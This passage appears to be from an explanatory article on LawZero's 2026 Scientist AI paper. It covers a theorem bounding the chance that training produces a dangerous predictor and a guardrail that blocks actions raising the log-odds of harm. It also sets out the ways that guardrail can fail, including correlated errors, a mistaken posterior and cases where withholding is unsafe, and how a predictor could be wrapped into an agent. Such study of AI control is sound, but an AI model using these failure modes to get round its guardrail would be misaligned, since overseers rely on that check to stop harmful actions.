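Training involves randomness, so it could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with never giving an answer. Its main theorem bounds the probability of getting such a predictor at any stage of training:

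$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \cdot R$$

$R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized predictors with about the same loss. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

The paper argues that $R$ should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one of its examples, a chatbot harms the mental health of 100 people, and the guardrail has to wrongly approve 100 replies to each person. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. $C$ should be small because training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors.

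This calculation illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it, because the paper doesn't rely on independence. Errors can occur together without coordination if they share a cause, such as an encoder that leaves out the toddler's hand. No one can calculate $C$ or $R$ in practice. Researchers could show that $R$ is not small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove that $R$ is small.

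The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and one such mistake is enough to get the valve turned. The theorem also uses the posterior to measure danger, so a predictor that matches a mistaken posterior can count as safe even while it lets gas into the room.

The guardrail in this paper is less pessimistic than the one in the 2024 theorem. It uses the predictor's single estimate of harm, which approximates the posterior average, and compares acting with withholding the answer. If leaving the pan on the hob has a 0.001 risk of a burn, carrying it past the table raises the log-odds of a burn by about 3.3, so a limit of 1 would block it. But a correct hypothesis with a posterior of one in a million would add at most 0.000001 to the average, even if it predicted certain disaster. The guardrail also depends on withholding being the safe choice. The paper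 says cases where it isn't need separate analysis, and a robot already tilting a pan of hot oil is one of them.

### A predictor inside an agent

Even a predictor without goals can become part of a system that has them. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some aim, take that action and repeat. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that no theorem about training can prevent this, because whether anyone writes such a program is a matter of governance.

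LawZero's researchers accept that the whole system may be an agent, but they argue that its goals would be in ordinary code that people can inspect, with the predictor checking each action. That is a good reason to prefer this arrangement to goals hidden in a network's weights, but it offers protection only if developers want the check. The paper does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of full agents built on the predictor.

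LawZero plans to combine its predictor with agents. Its immediate goal, according to The Logic, is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. The 2026 paper contains no experiments and describes no working system. It also doesn't give an algorithm for turning raw text into separate facts and claims. The researchers want to train the predictor from scratch rather than start from a language model, though they say tests with an adapted language model could provide useful evidence.

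LawZero's initial funding was 40 million dollars from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and testing the core components of Scientist AI. That September, the governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero a further 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times.
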